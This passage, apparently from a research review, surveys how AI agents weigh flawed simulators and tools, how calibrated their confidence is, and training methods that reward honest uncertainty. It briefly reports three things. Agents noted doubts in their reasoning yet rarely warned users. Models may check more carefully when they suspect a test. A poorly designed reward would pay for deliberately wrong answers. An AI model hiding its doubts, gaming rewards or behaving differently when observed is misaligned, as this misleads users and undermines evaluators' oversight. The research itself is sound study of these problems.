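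The flaws are also easier to find than many real ones, because a reader can detect them by comparing the code with the specification. The robot builders could not have found tyre slip this way, because no specification mentioned it. Hwang and colleagues also removed problems that could not be solved from the evidence in the files. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes cases in which an agent should admit that it can't tell and ask for a measurement. The problems cover one field and seven flaws, and every model chose from a fixed list of four designs.

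*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) describes MechSim, a system whose agents test simulators as well as read files. The agents list each simulator's assumptions and draw a graph of how its variables affect one another. They then change an assumption, rerun the simulator and see whether the result changes. For example, if a simulated school closure reduces infections, they can check whether the reduction depends on how the simulator represents contacts between children. A separate agent rejects explanations that the graph, the runs or the scientific literature does not support.

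MechSim ranked policies for COVID-19, measles and supply chains, and its rankings were compared with those from a more detailed "oracle" simulator. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, 82% of MechSim's top three COVID-19 policies were among those the oracle ranked highest, compared with 71% for the best of three other ways of using a language model. For measles, MechSim scored 61% and another method scored 72%. In a second task, the agents chose which simulator to use for a forecast. Their COVID-19 choices were scored against recorded deaths, and their supply-chain choices against Walmart sales records. MechSim's first choice was better than the other methods' in eight of nine combinations of field and language model.

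The forecasting task is a stronger test than the policy rankings because it uses real outcomes. But the main comparison leaves out the simple rule of picking the simulator that has predicted best so far. The scores are also averages, so they don't show whether MechSim's remaining errors come from trusting bad simulators or rejecting good ones.

In *Benchmarking performance judgment in open-weight LLM controller tuning* (2026), which Hwang and colleagues also cite, Chen, Shu and Li asked language models to rank fixed candidate controllers (programs that keep a machine or process at a set level) from simulation results. They varied how much information the models received. According to the paper's subtitle, control knowledge "does not ensure reliable gain ranking" (gains are a controller's adjustable settings). This agrees with SIRIS, where naming a flaw often didn't lead to the right choice.

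### Faulty tools

Agents also often repeat wrong results from tools other than simulators. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly changed what tools returned to 14 models. The tool most like a simulator was a code executor, which runs a program the agent wrote and returns the output. The researchers gave the agents arithmetic problems and changed the returned numbers by up to a factor of two in either direction, sometimes also flipping the sign.

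On average, the agents gave the altered number as their final answer 35.5% of the time. The rate was almost as high, 33.5%, on problems they could solve without the tool. When the errors were larger, it fell only to 24.5%. With altered web searches, the agents repeated the false information 68% of the time on average. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, were tested on some of the questions and repeated it about half the time.

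The agents had often noticed the problem. When one Qwen model gave an altered number as its answer, it had mentioned a conflict in its written reasoning 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. Yet across the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated altered content included a warning to the user. An agent that writes down a doubt about a simulator may therefore still report the result without mentioning that doubt.

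Asking agents to be more sceptical can make them less accurate when results are correct. Instructing six models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced their use of false results from 75% to 68%, but also cut their accuracy with correct results from 94% to 91%. An instruction to check conflicts with further tool calls reduced the use of false search results to 70% without that loss, and the use of false code executor results from 40% to 30%. Further calls are less promising for a simulator, because running the same simulator again will usually repeat its error. The agent would need a different simulator or a real test.

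The source of a result also seems to matter. The six models repeated the code executor's altered outputs 40% of the time when the outputs came from their own tool calls, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied them. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that agents trust their own tools too much. Still, a test that pastes simulation results into a question may miss errors that occur when an agent runs the simulator itself.

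*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) compared misleading evidence with no evidence. Agents answered questions by searching an encyclopedia that returned correct pages, wrong pages or nothing useful. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with correct pages, 52.7 with nothing useful and 2.8 with wrong pages. When a smaller model received a wrong page first and correct ones later, it recovered most of its score. The models are old, but the comparison is still useful. In SIRIS, every model did better overall with the flawed simulator than without one, so an agent that refused to use imperfect simulators would lose more than it gained.

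### Imperfect partners and the price of checking

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) introduces a test in which a model can pay for a measurement, which SIRIS does not allow. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with unreliable partners and makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on them, check them or help them. The rules state every price and probability, so the researchers could calculate the best action at each step.

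GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a first check in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it was not worth its price, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. In one example, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary checks the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved the next decision. The models less often skipped a check that was worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in eight of 42 such scenarios and Qwen3.8 in five.

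GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no mistakes here, but its judgment score in SIRIS was only 63. This suggests that its main difficulty is working out how a flaw affects a particular choice, rather than weighing known prices and probabilities, although the two tests also differ in other ways. Some other models have trouble with the weighing too. When Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence in 24 of the scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

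### Confidence in their own work

In practice, an agent has to estimate its own probability of success, and its estimate is usually too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time.

Agents tended to tell their successes from their failures better before starting than when they reviewed the finished work, even though they had more information by then. The difference was not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently above the success rate. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to, which could explain both results. Asking agents to look for bugs in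 their work gave the best calibration in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments. An agent could similarly estimate whether a simulation's results will hold in reality before it sees which design won, and afterwards look for reasons why the winner might fail.

Lowering every estimate is an easy way to improve calibration, but it may not help with decisions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. An agent that says 77% every time and succeeds 22% of the time has a Brier score of 0.47. Replacing every estimate with 22% improves the score to 0.17, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that a constant forecast can't show which tasks will fail.

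The Brier skill score measures the improvement over a forecast that always gives the average success rate, so a constant forecast scores zero at best. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), correcting the confidence of code-writing models greatly improved their Brier scores but left their skill scores close to zero. That study measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave to each piece of text. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the estimates agents stated in words were more useful for ranking, but they too needed correction to be read as probabilities. All these results concern the agents' own work, and an agent's calibration about a simulator could be better or worse.

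### What a good test would measure

Each of these tests measures part of what an agent needs. SIRIS separates the two directions of error, MechSim's forecasting task uses real outcomes, Chu and Huang put a price on checking, and the studies of confidence ask for probabilities. A test of whether an agent can act on simulations should combine all four. For each case it could work like this:

1. The agent receives a simulator, its documentation and the simulated result for a design. The evaluator knows how the design performed in reality and has not published it.
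2. The agent states the probability that the design will work.
3. The agent learns what it would gain or lose and what a real test costs. It then acts, buys the test or holds back.
4. The evaluator scores the stated probability against the real outcome, and adds up the gains, losses and test costs.

The agent should state its probability before it learns the stakes, because the stakes don't change the evidence. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tests this in code review by keeping the code and evidence fixed and checking whether a new rule about the stakes changes the risk a model reports. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) asks for the probability in a separate question that doesn't affect what the agent does next, and pairs each impossible task with a similar possible one. For long projects, an evaluator could ask for the probability again after each step. *Can an Agent Learn to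 Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the right answer at each step as the chance that the whole task will succeed, since more than one next step may be correct.

To see what the option to buy a test adds, suppose 85 of 100 designs work, a success gains 10, a failure loses 40, and a perfect test costs 3. Each of the three agents below chooses sensibly given its beliefs.

| What the agent believes | What it does | Total |
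|---|---|---|
| Every design has a 98% chance of working | Uses all 100 without testing | 250 |
| Every design has an 85% chance of working | Tests all 100 and uses the 85 that pass | 550 |
| 60 designs have a 98% chance and 40 have a 65% chance | Uses the 60, of which 59 work, and tests the 40, of which 26 pass | 690 |

The agent in the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but the one in the last row earns more because it assigns lower confidence to the designs that are more likely to fail. The overconfident agent in the first row and the calibrated one earn different totals only because agents can buy a test. If they could only accept or reject each design, both would accept all 100 and earn 250.

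A test in which half of the simulated results are wrong, as in SIRIS, measures both kinds of error efficiently, but it rewards agents for being more suspicious than they should be of a good simulator. Evaluators should therefore also report results for the error rate expected in use. They should also include some cases without a simulator, to show whether having one helps the agent.

The hardest part is finding real outcomes. Public docking results include thousands of failed molecules, but a model may have seen them in training, so new measurements are safer. Hwang and colleagues suggest a version of SIRIS in which models can request measurements within a budget. But if those measurements came from another simulator, the test would still not show how the agent's choices turn out in reality.

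### When the test is also a simulation

Most tests of agents take place in simulated surroundings, so their scores also have a sim-to-real gap. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) examined such a gap closely by giving GPT-6.1 Sol 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five shifts to direct two workers in Cairo by chat. The model had to produce as many USB desk lamps as possible, but it managed only two. Among other mistakes, it bought only one of the five lamp stands in a shop and never found more.

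They then used the messages and receipts to build a simulation of the first two shifts. A language model plays the workers, shops and traffic from a file of facts about the city. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamps in the simulation and again bought too few stands. It delivered an average of 9.2 when given a page of advice about where to buy parts and who could wire them. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 without the advice and 4.6 with it.

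To relate these scores to reality, Ahmed and Khalil use a version of the simulation lemma. For an agent that averages V in the real city and V̂ in the simulation over H steps, with a highest possible score of R, it gives

|V − V̂| ≤ R × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H),

where each ε is the simulator's error at one step, averaged over the situations this agent would reach in the real city. The simulation therefore needs to be accurate only where the agent goes. That is a good reason to build it from a real attempt, but an agent that works differently may reach situations nobody recorded. Claude Opus 5.5 dealt more often with shops the real workers had never visited, so its scores depend more on invented details.

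The formula gives no useful guarantee here. If the best possible score is 15 lamps and a trial has 150 steps, an error of 1% at each step would allow a gap of 22.5 lamps, which is more than the highest score. To guarantee a gap of at most one lamp, the average error would have to be below 0.05% per step. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate that error.

Ahmed and Khalil compared how often things went wrong in the real project and in the simulation. For six of eight kinds of setback, such as a shop not answering the phone, the ranges for the real and simulated rates overlapped. But all 44 long car rides in the simulation ran late, compared with four of six real ones. The real technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, while the simulated technicians who wired the lamps were on time in all 20. If each of those technicians' delays on the day of collection had lasted two hours, the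 trials with advice would have lost between 1.2 and 2.3 lamps each. With so few real cases, the real and simulated rates could be quite different even where their ranges overlap. They estimate that measuring the technicians' punctuality to within ten percentage points would take about 13 more projects like the one in Cairo.

Nothing yet shows whether an agent's score in Memphis predicts its success with real people, and one real attempt cannot settle the question. Researchers would have to run several agents in both settings and compare the results, as Choromanski and colleagues did with robots. Even then, the results might overstate how carefully agents check simulators in ordinary work, because models often suspect that they are being tested and may check more carefully when they do.

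## Training agents to state their uncertainty and act on it

To use an imperfect simulator well, an agent must state calibrated probabilities and act on them. It can do one without the other. In SIRIS, models often named a simulator's flaw and still chose the wrong design. An agent could also correctly state that a design has a 60% chance of working, then build it even though the stakes require at least 80%.

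Researchers mostly train agents to state their uncertainty and to act on it separately. They reward language models for stating accurate probabilities. In robotics and games, they change how much an agent learns from simulated experience, often without producing a probability that a person could use.

### Scoring rules that reward honest doubt

To train language models to reason, developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward does not encourage the model to report doubt.

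A proper scoring rule provides one. It is a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true chance. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is an example. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and an agent reports q, the average penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

If events happen 70% of the time, always reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 1.0 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. The agent can get below 0.21 only by learning more about the individual cases. Suppose half of the events have a 0.9 chance of happening and the other half have a 0.5 chance. An agent that can tell them apart and reports those chances gets an average penalty of 0.17, so the rule rewards knowledge as well as honesty.

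Developers could instead reward an agent for the results of its actions. With the earlier stakes, a gain of 10 or a loss of 40, this teaches the agent to act when the chance of success is above 0.8, but it gets the same reward for acting whether it estimates that chance at 0.82 or 0.99. If the loss later rises to 400, the threshold rises to 0.976 and the agent needs retraining. An agent that states a probability only has to compare it with the new threshold.

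The Brier score gives little incentive to be precise near such high thresholds, though. If an agent reports 0.99 when the true chance is 0.96, its expected penalty rises by only 0.0009, although the difference decides whether it should act. Under the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, the increase would be about 0.026.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

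Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with the usual reward, a method they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model reports exactly p, it earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. It therefore does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

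Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, report 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest answer at 50% confidence would receive a penalty of 0.25. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one brings this problem back, even with the reward for correctness. An honest answer at 50% confidence would then receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. The wrong answer would receive the higher reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that scoring rules with a bounded penalty avoid this problem if correctness has enough weight.

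They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points after training for correctness alone and 3 points with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively.

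On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after training for correctness alone, and 21 after training with the new reward. That is a large improvement, but a 21-point gap can still turn an expected gain into a loss.

The new reward mattered much more than the instructions. Damani and colleagues also had the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a number. Without this step, the gap on the original task rose from 3 to 9 points. Adding it to the model trained for correctness alone reduced that model's gap only from 37 to 34 points. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers worked almost as well as the new reward, with gaps of 7 points on the original task and 24 on the unfamiliar ones. Using a second model takes more computing, but developers can do it without retraining the agent.

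Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison with three models trained on mathematics and added their own method. The last column below gives the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy on mathematics | Gap on unfamiliar tasks | Telling right from wrong on unfamiliar tasks |
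|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 50 points | 50% |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 20 points | 54% |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 16 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 48 points | 55% |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 22 points | 66% |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 17 points | 69% |
| Llama-8B | Correctness only | 59.5% | 53 points | 52% |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 28 points | 64% |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 19 points | 64% |

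RLCR again removed about half or more of the gap, but it lowered the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by seven percentage points. RL-ARC trains the model to state a separate confidence in its reasoning. It penalizes any difference between the model's two confidences when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

With these extra penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 0.7 chance of being right earns the most by reporting about 0.58. The models were overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so lowering all their estimates would reduce that overconfidence even if they learned nothing about which answers were wrong. This may explain part of RL-ARC's advantage, because in two of the three models it was no better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones.

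### Learning from events that have since happened

An agent that judges a simulation has to predict a result that nobody has measured yet. Forecasting news events is a similar task, and many real outcomes are available. Researchers ask a model about past events, hide everything published after a cutoff date, and score its forecasts against what happened.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and later added 100,000 generated questions. A common training method made the model extremely overconfident. That method produces several forecasts for each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

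A small example shows why the division does harm. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model tries forecasts of 0.9 and 1.0. When the event happens, 1.0 scores better by 0.01. When it doesn't, 1.0 scores worse by 0.19, so 0.9 is the better forecast on average. But the division makes the two differences the same size, and 1.0 scores better nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty. In the experiment, 39% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale with the division, compared with 8% without it.

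The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better) on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market's prices scored 0.151. The trained model also had a smaller calibration gap than o1 (6 points instead of 9). It saw each training question only once, because it learned the answers when questions were repeated.

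A later study, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), used the logarithmic score to train a larger model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. Here the model has no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the question fixes the event and the model only supplies a probability. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that the model had not trained on, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration gap fell from 22 to 10 points.

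Another language model judged whether each event had happened, and such a judge can make mistakes. If it is wrong 5% of the time, it will record events that have a 98% chance as happening only 93% of the time. A model trained on those records learns to predict 93%. The difference hardly matters for most forecasts, but an agent with a threshold of 0.976 would never act.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used about 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister, and found that rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration. A version of the Brier score equivalent to Damani's reward hurt exploration on hard questions. The reason may be that a calibrated model with probability p of being correct receives an average reward of p². Raising p from 2% to 10% adds less than 0.01 to this reward, so the model gains little by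 searching for better answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a second reward for accuracy, which adds another 0.08 for the same improvement. They report that the improved calibration carried over to other kinds of questions.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If an event with a 30% chance happens, a forecast of 90% scores better than the correct forecast of 30%. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding single outcomes can teach models to rationalise whatever happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early, before forecasts drift towards 0% or 100%.

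Developers could train an agent to judge simulations in the same way wherever many real results are available, as with docked molecules. One real test per design would be enough, because random errors in individual results average out over many designs.

### Learning less from doubtful imagination

An agent with a world model can practise by simulating runs and learning from the predicted rewards. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) present LucidWM, a method that makes the agent learn less from predictions that its experience doesn't support. It applies to models such as Dreamer that describe each state as a set of categories and predict a probability for each category.

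These predictions can be very confident even for a combination of state and action that the agent has never tried. LucidWM therefore has the network output an amount of evidence for each category. The proportions give the prediction, and the total, S, gives the doubt:

u = 2 / (2 + S).

The doubt is 1% when the evidence S is 198 and 40% when S is 3. A standard Dreamer model in effect assumes S = 198 everywhere. During training, a penalty pushes S towards zero, and the transitions the agent has experienced raise it.

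Trust in a step is roughly 1 − u, where u is the doubt about that step, and trust in a run is the product of the trust in its steps. Suppose doubt is 40% for the third and fourth steps of a run and 1% for the others. Trust falls to 0.61 after the third step and 0.37 after the fourth, and stays there because every later state depends on those two predictions.

LucidWM uses trust in both learning and acting. To estimate the value of an action, Dreamer combines imagined rewards with the output of a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from a state. When trust is low, LucidWM relies less on the rest of the imagined run and more on the critic. When the agent compares plans, it multiplies each imagined reward by the trust at that point, so a large reward after a doubtful step counts for little. Earlier methods instead subtracted a penalty for uncertainty.

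Relying on the critic helps only if the critic is more accurate than the imagined run, and the critic has also learned from imagined runs. Wen and colleagues prove that, with fixed trust, the critic still converges to the policy's value inside the world model. Trust changes how fast the critic converges, so an error in the world model that is never corrected will eventually affect the critic too.

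To test whether low trust identifies bad predictions, the researchers dropped the least trusted fifth of imagined steps and measured the error in the rest. They compared only steps equally far into a run, since later predictions are usually worse. Over ten runs on simulated control tasks, this lowered the error by 11%. Ranking steps by the doubt at a single step instead lowered it by 7%, and ranking them by the spread of the predicted probabilities lowered it by 4%.

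In the broadest test, the agent played Crafter, a survival game, and chose among eight imagined futures at every step. Accounting for trust changed its choice 43% of the time and modestly reduced deaths, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps. In one maze run, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. LucidWM also learned Crafter much faster than Dreamer, the model it was built on, but it changes other parts of Dreamer too, so the faster learning can't be attributed to trust alone. All the experiments took place in games and simulated control tasks.

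Like disagreement in an ensemble, the doubt can rank plans, but an agent needs real outcomes to turn it into a probability of error. In one training run, the average error of one-step predictions fell about 25-fold while the doubt only halved, from 19% to 9%.

### Measuring trust against recorded runs

*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes MERL, a method for training robot control programs that take camera images and a written instruction. MERL bases trust in its world model on the model's measured errors. In each training cycle, the robot first collects new runs, and the world model is trained on them. MERL then replays the recorded actions in the world model and compares the predicted images with the recorded ones. It also compares the estimated task progress with a target based on whether the run succeeded.

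These differences give an error ε, averaged over recent cycles, which MERL converts to a trust score between 0 and 1:

χ = 1 / (1 + (ε/ε₀)^κ),

where ε₀ is a reference error and κ sets how sharply trust falls as errors grow. Imagined runs then receive a weight of 0.05 + 0.90χ in training and last 8 + 24χ steps, rounded down. If the error equals the reference, χ is 0.5, so half of the weight goes to imagined runs of 20 steps. At χ = 0.1, the weight is 14% and the runs last 10 steps.

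Some imagined segments within a cycle are better than others, so a separate network estimates the error of each one. MERL uses the segments with low estimated errors more often and gives them more weight. The estimates correlated with the actual errors at 0.68 and were less accurate further into a run.

The researchers used a benchmark of robot tasks with changed scenes to test versions with different parts switched on. Every version with further training collected the same number of new runs per cycle.

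| Source of training experience | Final success rate | Cycles to reach a high success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New runs only | 77.2% | 103 |
| Plus imagination from a fixed world model | 73.3% | 169 |
| The same, with trust | 75.1% | 146 |
| Plus imagination from an updated world model | 76.2% | 140 |
| The same, with trust per cycle only | 77.9% | 113 |
| The same, with trust per segment only | 77.5% | 122 |
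| The same, with both kinds of trust | 79.7% | 92 |

Imagination without trust was worse than no imagination, even when the world model kept learning. Imagination with both kinds of trust was 2.5 percentage points better than no imagination. In a separate comparison over three training runs, MERL averaged 79.7%, compared with 77.1% for an existing method without imagination, so the gain is probably real but small.

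The researchers also tested each program on a physical robot arm, with 20 trials of putting a block in a box and 20 of putting a lid on a pot. The program trained with MERL succeeded in 32 of its 40 trials, compared with 24 for the one trained with imagination but without trust and 22 for the one trained without imagination. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap (65–90% and 45–74%). All three programs learned from 50 demonstrations per task, without further practice on the robot. The results are encouraging, but the trials don't test how well trust works when a physical robot keeps collecting new runs.

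MERL does not require its control program to output an estimate of its trust. The training system adjusts the weights, and the finished program may be as confident in a new situation as one trained without trust.

### Training across many simulators

Roboticists have another way to handle simulator error, called domain randomisation. During training, they vary simulator properties such as friction, weight, lighting or delays, so that the agent learns behaviour that works in many versions of the simulator. If the real system resembles one of these versions, the behaviour will probably work there too.

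Suppose a robot is trained to walk on a floor whose friction is thought to be between 0.2 and 0.5, so training samples values evenly from that range. A fast gait scores 10 if friction is above 0.35 and nothing otherwise, while a slow gait always scores 6. The fast gait averages 5, so the robot learns the slow one. This is a sensible choice under uncertainty, but on a floor with friction of 0.45 the robot scores 4 less than it could each time, and it can't report that measuring the friction would be worthwhile. On an icy floor with friction of 0.05, which is outside the training range, even the slow gait may fail without warning.

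A control program with a memory can do better, because it can infer the friction from its first few steps and change its gait. But it learns to recognise only the differences its developers thought to vary. If they vary friction but every version of the simulator leaves out tyre bending, the program never encounters that error in training.

The agent can also use the varied simulators to estimate its uncertainty. If a design passes in 70 of 100 versions, the agent could report a 70% chance of success. This number depends on the range of variation someone chose, so it needs to be checked against real outcomes, like any other stated probability. The robot designers who required a pass in three of five versions used the share of passes to filter designs, without treating it as a probability.

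### Rewarding well-chosen tests

None of these methods trains an agent to find out whether a particular simulator is misleading it, or reduces its reward for running a real test. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trains a forecasting agent on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The agent chooses which web searches to run and which pages and price data to consult before it gives a probability, and the Brier score of that probability determines its reward. Training can therefore improve both how the agent gathers evidence and how it uses it.

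After training, the calibration gap fell from 19 to 13 points and the average number of search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The agent's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better). Both did worse than answering 50% to every question, which takes no research and would have scored 0.250. The market prices, which the agents couldn't see, scored 0.189. The reward doesn't penalize searches, and the agent mostly learned to stop repeating searches that had returned nothing, which is a simpler skill than deciding whether a test is worth running.

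*Real-world grounding in agentic AI* describes a method that trains language models on results from scientific simulators and teaches them to call a simulator when their own knowledge is insufficient. This improved their answers by 29% and their use of simulators by 12%. The method does not teach models when to doubt a simulator. The article also suggests rewarding agents for exploring where they are uncertain. Such a reward would need to exclude natural variation, or an agent could keep earning it by watching random events such as dice rolls.

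Developers could train agents on the combined evaluation proposed earlier, using a mix of sound simulators and flawed ones like those in SIRIS. They would score the agent's stated probability with a proper scoring rule, and its choice to act, test or hold back by the resulting gains and losses, minus the price of any tests. An agent would lose money by testing everything when the simulator is sound or testing nothing when it is flawed.

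### How training for uncertainty can fail

An agent can learn to hedge about everything. In Lee and Lee's experiment, RL-ARC cut the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence and its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50 points to 16. But its Brier score there was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving its average accuracy, 47%, as its confidence in every answer. It had become less overconfident without learning which answers to doubt. Developers can detect this with the Brier skill score, which compares a model's Brier score with that of a constant guess.

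Confidence learned with one simulator may also be wrong for another. Suppose developers train an agent on cases in which the simulator picks the wrong design half the time, and the agent learns to recognise a warning sign that is four times as common when the pick is wrong. When it sees the sign, it should put the chance of a wrong pick at 80%. If it later uses a simulator that picks the wrong design only 5% of the time, the same sign should raise that chance to about 17%. An agent that still estimates 80% will reject many good designs.

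Training on many simulators with different error rates should help, provided the agent also sees some evidence of each simulator's past accuracy. To check whether the skill transfers to new simulators, developers should keep some simulators out of training entirely and test the agent on those, as chemists do with whole series of molecules when they test predictive models.

Because real outcomes are scarce, developers may train an agent to judge a fast simulator's results by scoring its predictions against a slower, more detailed simulator. Suppose 95% of the designs that pass in the fast simulator also pass in the detailed one, but only 66% of those work in reality. A proper scoring rule would then teach the agent to give a design that passes in the fast simulator a 95% chance of working, although the real rate could be as low as 63%. The agent would be perfectly calibrated to the detailed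 simulator but overconfident about reality. A few dozen real tests would reveal this, but more simulated training can't.

The runs that MERL's main benchmark uses to measure trust also come from a simulator, so they show how far the world model departs from that simulator, not from a real kitchen or factory. The robot trials are therefore better evidence, even though there were only 40 for each method.
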